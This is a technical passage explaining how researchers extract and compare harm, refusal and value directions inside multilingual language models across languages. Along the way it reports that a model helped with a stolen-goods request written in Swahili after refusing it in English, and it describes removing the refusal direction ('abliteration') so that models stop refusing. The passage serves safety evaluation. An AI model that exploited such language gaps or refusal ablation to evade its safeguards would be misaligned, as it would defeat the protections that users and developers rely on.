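# Testing whether language models represent harmfulness, honesty and consent the same way across languages

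## What language-independent would mean for a concept inside a model

A multilingual language model reads and writes dozens of languages with one set of learned numbers. Researchers who study how these models work internally ask whether a concept keeps the same internal form when the language changes, or whether English and Swahili text produce different patterns that happen to lead to similar replies. The answer matters for concepts like harmfulness, honesty and consent because developers do most of their safety training in English and largely count on it carrying over to other languages.

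*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reports how Mistral-7B, a small open model, responded to a request for help finding a buyer for stolen goods. In English, the model declined and suggested reporting the goods to the authorities. Native speakers had also rewritten the request in everyday Swahili, and the model answered that version with a greeting, a promise to find the buyer and the start of a list. It answered a literal Swahili translation with only a muddled sentence about Google Translate, neither refusing nor helping.

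It is hard to tell what went wrong from the replies alone. Oppong and colleagues argue that the model understood the everyday Swahili but failed to connect that understanding to a refusal. However, their note beside the example records only "limited understanding" of the prompt, so the model may not have understood the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) describes a test in which four models had to write English summaries of harmful goals. They recovered 99.2 percent of the goals written in English, but between 10.0 and 48.4 percent of those in four lower-resource languages. A model that has not understood a request may still give a harmless-looking answer, which a careless evaluator would count as safe.

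The comparison therefore has to be between the model's internal states. For harm to be the same concept in both languages, the internal difference between the stolen-goods request and an innocent one, such as finding a buyer for used furniture, would have to be the same in English and Swahili. It would also have to affect the reply in the same way.

### Tokens, layers, activations and directions

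A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it splits some languages into much smaller pieces than others. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) counted about 1.1 tokens per word of the English original for Mandarin prompts and 8.2 for Telugu prompts, using the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

For each token the model holds a list of numbers, 3,584 of them in this case. That list is the activation. It passes through a stack of layers (28 here), and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, write it as

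$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell j}$ is the contribution of attention head $j$ (a component that brings in information from earlier tokens), and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is the contribution of a block that works on one token at a time. Because attention keeps bringing in earlier material, the last token of a prompt can carry a summary of the whole request, and many studies read the activation there.

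A list of 3,584 numbers is also a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions, which is why researchers can speak of directions. In *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) use contrast pairs, such as a request for a tutorial on making breakfast and one for a tutorial on making a bomb. Subtracting the breakfast activation from the bomb activation, and averaging the differences over many such pairs, gives a direction from harmless towards harmful. Multiplying a new prompt's activation by this direction entry by entry and adding up the products gives the prompt's score. A higher score means the prompt lies further in the harmful direction.

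Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how closely two directions agree. It is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions are close to perpendicular. With 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02 (one over the square root of the dimension). A cosine of 0.4 between a concept's English and Swahili directions is therefore far above the level expected for random directions, but still well short of 1. Real activations do not fill the space evenly, though, so directions for unrelated concepts are a fairer baseline than random ones.

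### An older version of the problem

Researchers compared vectors across languages before they began probing chatbots. Word embeddings give each word one fixed vector, based on the words that appear near it, and researchers long trained them separately for each language. The axes of such a space are arbitrary, so the English and Swahili vectors for "dog" need not be similar. But the relations between words can match across languages, with "dog" near "cat" and both far from "Tuesday" in each space. If they do, a simple map fitted on some translation pairs will align the two spaces, and words left out of the fitting should land near their translations. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) applies this idea to language models, on the grounds that steering with one language's sentiment direction will fail in another if the two directions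 are disjoint.

A concept direction is also a vector, so the same maps and tests apply to it. But a multilingual model runs every language through the same weights, so the 1,207th number at layer 15 is the same coordinate whether the prompt is in English or Swahili. Researchers can therefore check whether two directions agree without first fitting a map, as they would have to for separately trained models. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared three separately trained models, which have no common coordinates, and found that the relations among concept vectors agreed more closely than the words each vector promoted. The top-20 word lists for the same concept had an average overlap of 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is small but above chance. Even with common coordinates, directions from two languages may not match, since a model could represent harm in Swahili in dimensions that English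 hardly uses.

### Four claims of rising strength

"The model represents harm the same way in English and Swahili" can mean any of the following.

1. Readable in each language: some direction separates harmful from harmless prompts in English, and some direction does so in Swahili.
2. Matching through a map: a map between the languages carries the Swahili direction onto the English one.
3. Matching with no map: the two directions already point the same way in the model's own coordinates.
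4. Doing the same causal work: a push along the direction changes the model's behaviour in the same way in both languages.

Readability needs the least evidence, because a direction extracted from some Swahili prompts only has to sort other Swahili prompts. Xu and colleagues tested this for seven value concepts, including harmfulness and truthfulness, in 16 languages and three model families. Even the smallest models sorted more than 65 percent of pairs correctly, averaged over the concepts, in every language present in their training data, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Such accuracy does not show that the directions agree across languages. In the same study, the Swahili directions in BLOOMZ-7B1, whose training text was 0.015 percent Swahili, were among those that agreed least with the directions of other languages.

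A match through a map counts as evidence only if the map was fitted on other material, such as ordinary translated sentences, and still carries the Swahili harm direction onto the English one. A map fitted on the harm directions themselves proves nothing, because some rotation carries any vector onto any other of the same length. Being able to read harm in each language does not guarantee a match. Suppose that a model's Swahili harm direction lay close to its direction for shame, and the English one close to its direction for danger. Each would sort prompts well in its own language, but a map that had learned shame and danger correctly would carry the Swahili harm direction close to English shame instead of English harm.

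An even stricter requirement is that a concept's directions in two languages match without any map between the languages. In a model with only two dimensions, English harm could point east and Swahili harm north, with everything else in Swahili rotated by the same quarter-turn. One rotation would align the languages perfectly, but the cosine between the two harm directions would still be zero. To show a direct match, researchers need a high cosine between separately extracted directions, at the same layer and token position, from prompts that differ only in language. Oppong and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.46 between English and literal Swahili in Llama-3.1-8B, but −0.15 in Mistral and −0.02 in Qwen2.5. Their harmless prompts came from a different dataset in each language, so the low figures may partly reflect differences in the prompts' content.

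There is a cheaper test, which is to train a probe on English and see whether it works on Swahili. Success shows that the English direction is useful in Swahili. It does not show that Swahili's own direction is the same one, and Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found the gap within English alone. Llorente-Saguer read the same prompts at the same layer in two ways, once by taking each coordinate's highest value across the prompt's tokens and once at the final token. The two readings gave harm directions about 73 degrees apart, a cosine of roughly 0.3. Yet each direction still sorted prompts under the other reading with an AUROC above 0.9. (AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one; guessing gives 0.5.)

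None of this shows whether the model uses the direction, since activations can contain information that doesn't affect the reply. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, researchers steer the model by adding the direction to the activations or removing it, and compare the effect with that of an arbitrary direction of the same size. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the cross-lingual version of this test for refusal. If the direction encodes something language-independent, a vector from one language should change behaviour in the others.

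Opiełka and colleagues give the best reason not to infer from a representation's geometry that it causes behaviour. They had four models complete seven kinds of relation, such as antonyms, as open questions in English, as open questions in another language, and as multiple choice. They then ranked the attention heads by how much each head's output helped to restore the right answer when transplanted into a scrambled prompt, and again by how consistently each head represented the relation across formats. At most four heads appeared in the top 20 of both rankings. The heads that did most to restore the answer also encoded the format. When a vector built from their response to French antonym prompts was added while Llama-3.1-70B processed the word "salty", it made the French fragments "su" and "dou" more likely, whereas the vector from the consistent heads made "sweet" more likely. The study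 didn't test values, and the vectors from the consistent heads also steered the models, though more weakly. Still, the direction that varies least across languages need not be the one that drives behaviour.

The claims are not strictly ordered either, because a direction from one language can have causal effects in another even when the two languages' directions look unrelated. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found a cosine of about −0.01 between the refusal directions of English and Bashkir, a Turkic language with few digital resources, at the layer she tested. Yet adding the English direction cut the model's compliance with harmful Bashkir requests from 88 to 41 percent. Removing the Bashkir direction did not raise compliance even in Bashkir, so that direction was probably a poor estimate.

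### The word, the recognition and the refusal

A direction labelled "harm" could reflect harmful-sounding vocabulary, the model's recognition that a request is harmful, or its decision to refuse.

A probe can seem to detect a concept when it is detecting vocabulary. Balani and Panda applied an English-trained harmfulness probe to Swahili, where it reached an AUROC of 0.991 when the harmless prompts were everyday instructions that looked nothing like the harmful ones. When they trained and tested with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, the Swahili score fell to 0.786, while English stayed at 0.997. Much of the apparent transfer to Swahili seems to have depended on wording.

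*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates a model's recognition of harm from its refusal. It compares activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template markers that precede the reply. The difference is informative when the model errs by accepting a harmful request. Activations for these requests lay closer to those for other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to those for accepted requests at the end of the prompt. The earlier position yields a harmfulness direction and the later one a refusal direction, and the paper reports a cosine of only about 0.1 between them in Llama 2.

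Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so a refusal doesn't show which one was added. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a user's request to make a cake could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The switch to "Certainly" is the stronger evidence. In the discussion under their online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers explain that the refusal direction brings out words of refusal directly. "No" is such a word, so the model could have kept answering "No" even if its judgement had changed.

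Llorente-Saguer found a similar separation using a different method on 12 small models. Some were "abliterated" copies, meaning that other developers had deleted the refusal direction from their weights. Harm was as readable in those copies as in the originals, to within 0.003 AUROC. *HARC* (2026), a fine-tuning method, starts from the same separation and couples the harm and refusal directions to make models safer. Llorente-Saguer also warns that a probe finds a direction specific to one way of reading the activations, which need not be the feature the model uses. Cross-lingual studies therefore have to use the same reading procedure for every language. A cosine of 0.3 between the English and Swahili directions is little evidence that the languages differ if changing the procedure within English also gives 0.3.

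The refusal direction has the strongest evidence behind it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that removing it stops a chat model from refusing harmful requests and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Later work found that the English direction has much the same effect in many other languages. This is better evidence for a shared refusal mechanism than for a shared representation of harm, because the direction produces refusals whatever the request is about. A model could refuse English requests because it detects the harm and Swahili requests because they contain a few alarming words, and the refusal direction would still work in both languages.

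Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages, has the opposite arrangement, in which recognition of harm is shared across languages but the machinery of refusal mostly is not. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) measured mid-network cosines of about 0.9 between the model's English harm direction and those of five Indian languages. The change that produces the refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction and came in late layers, where the parts of the network most associated with harm hardly overlapped between English and the other languages.

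A study's labels are not enough to tell which of these it has measured. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, describe a harmfulness direction, but they compute it at the final token with the method others use for the refusal direction, and removing it brings refusal close to zero in one of their models. They found that this direction still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in languages where refusal has fallen by half. Some signal clearly survives in those languages, but it is less clear whether it is recognition of harm or a refusal signal too weak to take effect.

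### One harm direction or several

Referring to "the" harmfulness direction also assumes that harm is a single concept. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B, each for a different harm, from racial hate to employment scams. In all layers but one, a single dominant direction accounted for at least 95 percent of the variance among the probe directions. Yet when they removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes, those also classified well, so one direction per category did not capture all the information the model had about that harm.

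The evidence is limited. Each category had ten prompts, all in English. The harmless baseline was another ten prompts, so part of what the 55 directions share may just be how they all differ from that baseline. "Weapons" and "attack" scored high on the weapons probe, but so did "Halifax" and "the". *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports more variety among harmfulness directions, which differ between risk categories more than refusal directions do.

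If harm is a small family of directions, some may match between English and Swahili while others differ, and comparing a single averaged direction can suggest a false difference or hide a real one. With a common set of harmless prompts, a difference in means is an average of the category directions, weighted by the number of prompts in each category. Test sets with more fraud in English and more violence in Swahili would therefore give different averages even if every category direction matched. Two averages could also be very similar while the direction for one rare category, such as abuse aimed at a local ethnic group, differed between the languages. Researchers with enough prompts can guard against both errors by extracting a direction for each category and comparing those.

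## Extracting a concept direction in each language and comparing them

To compare the harm directions of English and Swahili, researchers need matched prompts in both languages, a fixed rule for reading activations from them, and a measure of how similar the two directions are. A small choice about any of these can change the result as much as switching languages does, so the design needs the most care.

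### Writing the contrast pairs

The two prompts in a contrast pair should differ only in harmfulness, but such pairs are hard to write. Xu and colleagues built their harmfulness data by pairing harmful instructions with unrelated harmless ones. One pair contains a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities and a question about customer segments that ends "In 3 bullet points". These prompts also differ in topic, grammatical form and whether they ask for a format. Averaging removes differences that vary from pair to pair, but differences that recur across pairs end up in the direction.

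One of their results looks suspicious for this reason. The harm direction of LLaMA2-chat-70B sorted 98.1 percent of Chichewa pairs correctly, although Chichewa is not among the training languages Xu and colleagues list for the model. The same model scored 59.7 percent in Chichewa on everyday morality, where the two sentences in a pair may differ by only a few words (exposing the truth or covering it up). Harm may be easier to detect, but a model with little ability in a language probably gets some of its success from layout, punctuation or borrowed words.

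A better pair keeps the request and changes one element, such as finding a buyer for stolen goods versus used furniture. The word "stolen" alone would then identify the harmful prompt, so the set also needs harmless prompts with alarming words (how to report stolen goods) and harmful prompts without them.

Researchers should divide the pairs into one part for fitting the direction, one for choosing the layer and one for testing. All translations of a prompt should go in the same part. If researchers fit the direction on the English version of a prompt and test it on the Swahili translation, success may reflect the prompt's subject matter rather than the concept.

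### Literal translation or localised prompts

A literal translation keeps the request constant, so a difference between two languages' directions is less likely to come from different content. But translated text tends to follow English phrasing, which could make a model's Swahili activations more similar to its English ones than they would be for text that Swahili speakers wrote. Localised prompts test the concept as speakers express it, but the content can change along with the wording.

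Oppong and colleagues built both a literal and a localised set of prompts. Native speakers corrected Google's translations to make the literal set, then rewrote those prompts to fit local usage, checked one another's work and settled disagreements by discussion. Some rewrites were tiny, such as a Swahili request for a fake bank account in which only the word for "fake" changed, from "bandia" to "feki", a borrowing from English. Others changed the meaning. In the localised Hausa set, a question about whether American Indians are genetically less capable became a question about people from India born in America. If a model treats those two prompts differently, the change of subject may be the reason.

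Using both literal and localised harmful prompts is best, each paired with harmless prompts written in the same style. Oppong and colleagues instead subtracted a single harmless average from both harmful averages, and found cosines of 0.95 to 0.996 between the resulting directions. Some of that agreement comes from using the same harmless average for both. If the harmless prompts lie far from both harmful sets, the two directions will be nearly the same even if the harmful sets differ in ways that matter.

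How well the translations were checked also varies widely. Ivanova checked machine translations into Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir using knowledge of Russian, Farsi and Turkish, and had the least confidence in the Bashkir. Bashkir was also the language whose refusal direction looked unrelated to the English one, possibly because of bad translation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extracted a direction in 31 languages that separates a model's default assistant persona from characters it can play. GPT-5.6 Sol translated each item into 30 languages in a single call, which was meant to reduce translation bias, but no native speakers checked the output.

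Machine translation is generally worse for Chichewa than for French, so translation noise alone could produce the lower agreement that these studies report for low-resource languages. Xu and colleagues argue that translation noise matters little because similar noise affects all languages at once, but this seems too optimistic given the difference in translation quality.

A native speaker who has not seen the English should say what each prompt asks for and whether it is harmful, because a fluent translation can still have the wrong meaning. If the answers don't match the English prompt, researchers should fix the translation or drop the whole pair from every language. Dropping it from only one language would again leave the languages with different prompt sets.

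### Choosing the token and the layer

Every prompt produces an activation for each token at each layer, so the researcher has to choose which ones to use. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, separately measures each language's harm signal at the end of the user's instruction and its refusal signal after the instruction, following the split that Zhao and colleagues found.

The same instruction can end on different words in different languages, though. One of Ivanova's prompts asks for an article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. The English version ends on "heroin" and the Bashkir version ends on the verb "write", so activations at those two tokens will differ partly because the words do. The template tokens that follow the instruction are identical in every language, so comparing activations there is cleaner, but those activations encode more about refusal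 than the ones at the end of the instruction.

Averaging activations over all tokens avoids depending on the last word. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared several ways of choosing which tokens to read for truth probes and chose the average. But averages are sensitive to how finely a tokenizer splits a language. Yoo and colleagues also averaged, and found that the more tokens a language needed per character, the less its assistant direction resembled the English one (a rank correlation of −0.875). Part of that association remained after they accounted for each language's share of web text. It is therefore worth reading activations at two or more positions and checking whether the languages rank in the same order at each.

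Comparing directions at only one layer can suggest a difference between languages that isn't real. Ivanova found a near-zero cosine between English and Bashkir at layer 30, the layer used for English. But across all layers, agreement with English peaked at about layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik. Studies should report the cosine at every layer, because a cosine that is low at the chosen layer and clearly higher elsewhere is a sign of this error.

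Picking the highest point on the curve creates the opposite bias, because a model with 48 layers, read at five token positions, gives 240 chances to find a high cosine. To account for this, researchers can choose the layer on one set of prompts and measure the cosine on another, or compare the maximum with the maximum for an unrelated concept, found the same way.

### Computing the direction, by averages or by a probe

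With $n$ harmful prompts $x_i^+$ and $n$ harmless prompts $x_i^-$ in language $\ell$, the difference in means is

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^-)$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation at the chosen token and layer. This equals the average of the differences within pairs.

The subtraction removes anything common to all prompts in a language. Suppose that every Swahili activation is the sum of a part $u(x)$ that depends on the request and a constant offset $b$ that marks the text as Swahili. Writing $\bar u^+$ and $\bar u^-$ for the two averages of $u(x)$,

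$$v_{\text{sw}} = (\bar u^+ + b) - (\bar u^- + b) = \bar u^+ - \bar u^-$$

The offset cancels, however large it is, provided that it is the same for harmful and harmless prompts.

A probe learns its direction by fitting labels. The usual choice, logistic regression, estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful as

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + t)$$

where $w$ is the probe's direction, $t$ sets its threshold and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Here the offset does not cancel, because it adds $w \cdot b$ to every Swahili score. Say that harmful English prompts score around 2 and harmless ones around −2, with the threshold at 0. If the Swahili offset is worth −3, harmful Swahili prompts score −1 and harmless ones −5. The probe then labels everything harmless and gets half the prompts right, the same as guessing, even though it ranks them perfectly. AUROC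 depends only on the ranking, so it would still be 1. Researchers can restore the accuracy by subtracting each language's average activation first, as long as the average comes from equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

Such shifts do occur. In Llama-3.1-8B, Oppong and colleagues found that Swahili prompts had negative raw scores on the English refusal direction, although the Swahili difference in means pointed partly the same way as the English one. Yoo and colleagues tested a safety method that raises activations scoring below a threshold on the assistant direction and leaves the rest unchanged. With the threshold set in English, the model's default state scored above it in English but below it in all 30 other languages.

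The difference in means is usually the safer choice for comparing geometry. It has no settings to tune, whereas changing the strength of a probe's regularisation (the penalty on large weights) can change the probe's direction without affecting how well it sorts prompts. A probe is often better at classification, so it is useful for testing transfer across languages.

### Three measures of agreement

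The ordinary cosine between directions $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity ignores the vectors' lengths and treats all coordinates equally, so one very large coordinate can dominate it. For example, if two perpendicular vectors of length 1 each gain an extra coordinate with the value 3, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.9. Some models do have a coordinate with extreme values. If the cosine drops sharply when that coordinate is removed, the match was false. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of negation, sets that coordinate to zero in Gemma models before taking cosines.

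The second measure is transfer, tested from English to Swahili and from Swahili to English. Xu and colleagues count a transfer as successful if the English direction does at least as well on Swahili as Swahili's own direction. That test is easy to pass when the Swahili direction is poor, so both scores should be reported.

Directions with higher cosine similarity often transfer better between languages. *PRISM* (2026), a study of steering in models that call software tools, found the strongest transfer between Portuguese and Spanish, whose directions had cosines of 0.83 to 0.95. Transfer was weakest for English and Hindi, whose directions were the least aligned, with cosines of 0.41 to 0.82. However, cosine predicted the size of the effect poorly. In Qwen, directions raised the rate of rule violations by an average of about 64 percentage points in other languages and 59 in the language they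 were extracted from.

The third measure, the Mahalanobis cosine, weights the comparison by how much the activations vary in each direction:

$$\cos_\Sigma(a,b) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}\;\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma\, b}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, a table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. The result is exactly the correlation between the scores that the two directions give to the same prompts. It can differ sharply from the ordinary cosine. In two dimensions, let $a = (1, 3)$ and $b = (1, -3)$. Their ordinary cosine is −0.8. If activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the axes, the Mahalanobis cosine is 91/109, or about 0.83. The directions disagree only where the prompts hardly differ, so they rank the prompts in much the same way.

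Ying and colleagues tested how well the Mahalanobis cosine and the ordinary cosine predicted transfer between probes for different kinds of truth, all in English. The Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98 percent of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with known answers, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for at least 95 percent, while the ordinary cosine ranged from 1 to 55 percent. So probes can transfer well even when their ordinary cosine is low. This can also happen when harmful and harmless prompts lie so far apart that even a rough direction separates them.

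The Mahalanobis cosine is not enough on its own. If $\Sigma$ is computed from pooled English and Swahili prompts, the difference between the languages may be the largest source of variation and dominate the measure, so each language needs its own $\Sigma$. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts also contributes to $\Sigma$, so any two directions that separate them well will have correlated scores, and the measure will partly repeat the transfer result. Computing $\Sigma$ separately within the harmful and harmless prompts, then averaging the two, removes that overlap. A dimension in which prompts barely vary can also still affect the model's reply when researchers shift activations along it. The ordinary cosine is therefore more relevant to whether adding the English vector has the same effect as adding the Swahili one.

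Probe scores can also be high when the directions differ. Oppong and colleagues found that an English probe on Mistral gave harmful Swahili prompts a fairly high probability of being unsafe, even though the English and Swahili directions had a negative cosine. They suggest that the probe responds to broad unsafe-like features. But they plot these probabilities only for harmful prompts, and an offset that moved all Swahili text towards "unsafe" would produce the same curve. Running the probe on harmless Swahili prompts would distinguish these explanations.

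### What a cosine has to beat

A cosine of 0.1 can be unremarkable even in 4,096 dimensions, if the data effectively occupy far fewer. Random directions typically have cosines of about 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions, but about 1/10 when confined to 100. Ying and colleagues put the effective number of dimensions in their data at fewer than 100 in one place and fewer than 200 in another, out of 8,192.

Xu and colleagues measured a fairer baseline, the cosine between directions for different concepts. English and French vectors for the same value had average cosines of 0.92 to 0.95, while vectors for different values, such as fairness in English and toxicity in French, still averaged 0.44 to 0.54. A cosine of 0.5 between two harm directions would therefore be no higher than the cosine between two different values. The English–Swahili cosine of 0.46 in Llama-3.1-8B is also within the range for different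 values, but it came from a different model and different prompts, so the baseline would have to be measured again in that model before dismissing the match.

Those seven values are related, since each contrasts something good with something bad. The 0.5 could reflect a general sense of good and bad, or a quirk of how the datasets pair their examples. Adding a contrast between good and bad that doesn't involve harm, such as a tasty meal and a bland one, and a neutral contrast, such as past and future tense, would help distinguish these explanations. If the Swahili harm direction is no closer to the English harm direction than to the English blandness direction, the model may share only a general sense of "bad" between the two languages.

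A third baseline reuses the existing prompts. Researchers split them into two arbitrary groups, use the same split in both languages, and compute the difference in means. The resulting direction reflects only chance differences in subject matter between the groups. If it matches across languages as well as the harm direction does, the model represents translations similarly in general, and the match is not specific to harm.

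Each baseline has to use the same extraction method as the main result. When Yoo and colleagues extracted the assistant persona with a second method, the average cosine similarity with English in low-resource languages rose from 0.577 to 0.713. The ranking of high-, medium- and low-resource languages stayed the same, so comparisons within one method are more trustworthy than absolute values.

Random directions remain a useful baseline for steering. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026), which includes a study of grammar probes in 17 languages, subtracts the average effect of twenty random directions in each target language.

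### How noise hides sharing

A direction computed from a limited number of prompts is the true direction plus random error. In thousands of dimensions, the errors for two languages are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true directions. They lengthen both vectors but barely change their dot product, which pulls the cosine towards zero.

Researchers can measure this by extracting each language's direction twice, from separate samples, and taking the cosine between the two results. That cosine is the direction's reliability, $r$. The observed and true cosines are then related by

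$$\cos_{\text{true}} \approx \frac{\cos_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{en}} \, r_{\text{sw}}}}$$

If the English direction has a reliability of 0.9 and the Swahili direction 0.4, an observed cosine of 0.3 implies a true cosine of about 0.3/√(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.5. The uncorrected value would considerably underestimate how similar the two directions are.

Noise does not always explain a low cosine between languages. Yoo and colleagues repeated their extraction and got reliabilities of 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili, but the cosine between the two languages was only 0.378. Correcting for noise raises it to about 0.41, so noise explains very little of the gap. Repeating the extraction detects only random error, so a mistranslation present in both runs would make both wrong without reducing their agreement.

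Noise is likely to affect low-resource languages more, because their directions tend to be shorter. Suppose the harmful and harmless averages are 5 units apart and individual prompts typically lie 50 units from their group's average. With 100 unrelated prompts on each side, the squared error is 2 × 2,500/100 = 50 and the squared signal is 25, which gives a reliability of 25/75, or 0.33. Using 1,000 prompts on each side would raise the reliability to 0.83. Doubling the distance between the averages to 10 units would raise it to 0.67 with 100 prompts on each side. When the model separates a concept weakly in some language, an equally reliable direction therefore requires more prompts in that language. Well-matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts reduce the number needed, because much of the variation cancels within each pair.

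The correction assumes that the errors in the two directions are independent, but English prompts and their Swahili translations share accidental emphases. For example, a sample with many drug requests tilts both directions the same way and inflates the cosine. It is safer to compute the English direction from one half of the items and the Swahili direction from the other half, and to base the reliabilities on halves too. The correction also can't be trusted when a reliability is close to zero, because it multiplies a small cosine by a large, uncertain factor. In that case, the right conclusion is that the direction has not been found.

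Adding languages increases the number of pairs faster than the amount of evidence, because pairs that share a language are not independent. Seventeen languages give 272 ordered pairs, but a bad estimate for one language makes 32 of them unreliable. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, the Hindi probe was right only 37.5 percent of the time in Hindi itself, although the study capped every language at 300 examples to keep training sizes comparable. The link between linguistic distance and the benefit of steering over the random baseline was highly significant when the analysis treated pairs as independent (p = 0.0006), but not when it used languages as the unit (p = 0.155).

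### Cues that imitate or hide a shared concept

Length and template cues are the easiest to miss because they produce high scores. If harmful prompts are short commands and harmless ones are long questions, a direction for "command" will look like a direction for harm, and it may transfer well between languages. In an exploratory report on Olmo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace tracked harm directions in English through the model's training and found AUROCs of about 0.9 close to the start, when the network had learned almost nothing. Rewording the test prompts cut these early scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. With harmless prompts that kept the structure of the harmful ones, the untrained network scored closer to chance.

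An untrained copy of the model is a useful control because any prompts it can separate are separable without a concept of harm. If prompt length or punctuation alone can sort the prompts, the direction may reflect those features instead of harm. To avoid this, researchers can match the prompts for length and sentence type within each language, measuring length in that language's own tokens. When the activations come from replies, researchers can cut every reply to the same length. Yoo and colleagues did this in one check, keeping only the first 96 tokens, and the model's default state was still closer to its English one in languages with more web text.

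Borrowed words create a similar problem. Ivanova's request about the president contains recognisable forms of "president" and "heroin" in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, so a model that has learned the Russian words could respond to them without representing the sentence's meaning. If borrowed words are causing a false match, agreement should fall when the prompts containing them are removed or when native terms replace them. Where no native term exists, the harmless prompts should also include the borrowed word, for example in a question about treatment for heroin addiction.

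Topic differences between the harmful and harmless sets can make the directions from two languages look more or less similar than they are. Oppong and colleagues, for example, took their harmless English prompts from a prompt-safety dataset but their harmless Twi prompts from a collection of parallel English and Twi text. Part of the Twi direction may therefore reflect the difference between a request and an ordinary sentence, which the English direction would lack. To check for this, researchers can compute the difference between two harmless sets in one language. If the result resembles the harm direction, that direction partly reflects topic. Translating one harmless set into every language avoids the problem.

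Translation errors mostly make a model's representations look less shared across languages than they are. In the Belarusian version of a prompt about body shaming, the translator transliterated "body shaming" into Cyrillic and added "(or shame)" in brackets. Errors like this can go unnoticed in a large dataset, but they tend to show when native speakers disagree with a prompt's label or when the model cannot restate the request in English. Researchers can roughly estimate the effect of such errors by translating the Swahili prompts back into English, extracting a harm direction from the result and comparing it with the original English direction. If the two English directions have a cosine of only 0.6, a similar cosine between the Swahili and English directions may reflect the translation more than the model. Translating back can add new errors or smooth over earlier ones, so this check does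 not replace having a native speaker read the prompts.

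## Fitting a linear map between two languages

A near-zero cosine between the English and Swahili harm directions may mean that the model represents harm differently in Swahili, or only that it represents all Swahili content in different dimensions from English. A linear map between the two languages, fitted on text unrelated to harm, can help distinguish these explanations.

### How the method arose

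The method comes from word translation. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained separate word embeddings for English, Spanish and Czech, and noticed that the words for numbers and animals formed similar arrangements in English and Spanish. They then used the 5,000 most frequent English words and their translations from Google Translate to fit a matrix that mapped each English vector close to the vector of its Spanish translation. For the next 1,000 words, which were not used in the fitting, the nearest Spanish vector was the right translation 33 percent of the time, and one of the nearest five was right 51 percent of the time. Much larger training corpora raised these figures to 53 and 75 percent. All these scores are somewhat too low because synonyms counted as errors.

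Xing, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Normalized Word Embedding and Orthogonal Transform for Bilingual Word Translation*, pointed out that this procedure fitted the map by minimising straight-line distance but searched for translations using cosine similarity, which ignores length. They scaled every vector to length 1 and allowed only orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the space and so preserve lengths and angles. With 300-dimensional embeddings, English–Spanish accuracy rose from 30 to 39 percent. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, then improved the search step and showed that the map can be fitted without a dictionary for some language pairs.

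### The algorithm

The fit starts from a seed dictionary of $n$ translation pairs. For a language model, these can be pairs of words or whole sentences, and the vector for each word or sentence is its activation at a fixed token and layer. The English vectors form the columns of a matrix $X$, and the vectors for their Swahili translations form the columns of $Y$, in the same order. Each activation has $d$ numbers, so both matrices are $d \times n$.

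Researchers usually centre the vectors first by subtracting each language's average. This removes the constant offset that marks a text as, for example, Swahili, so the map doesn't have to account for it. Dividing each vector by its length then stops a few very long vectors from dominating the fit.

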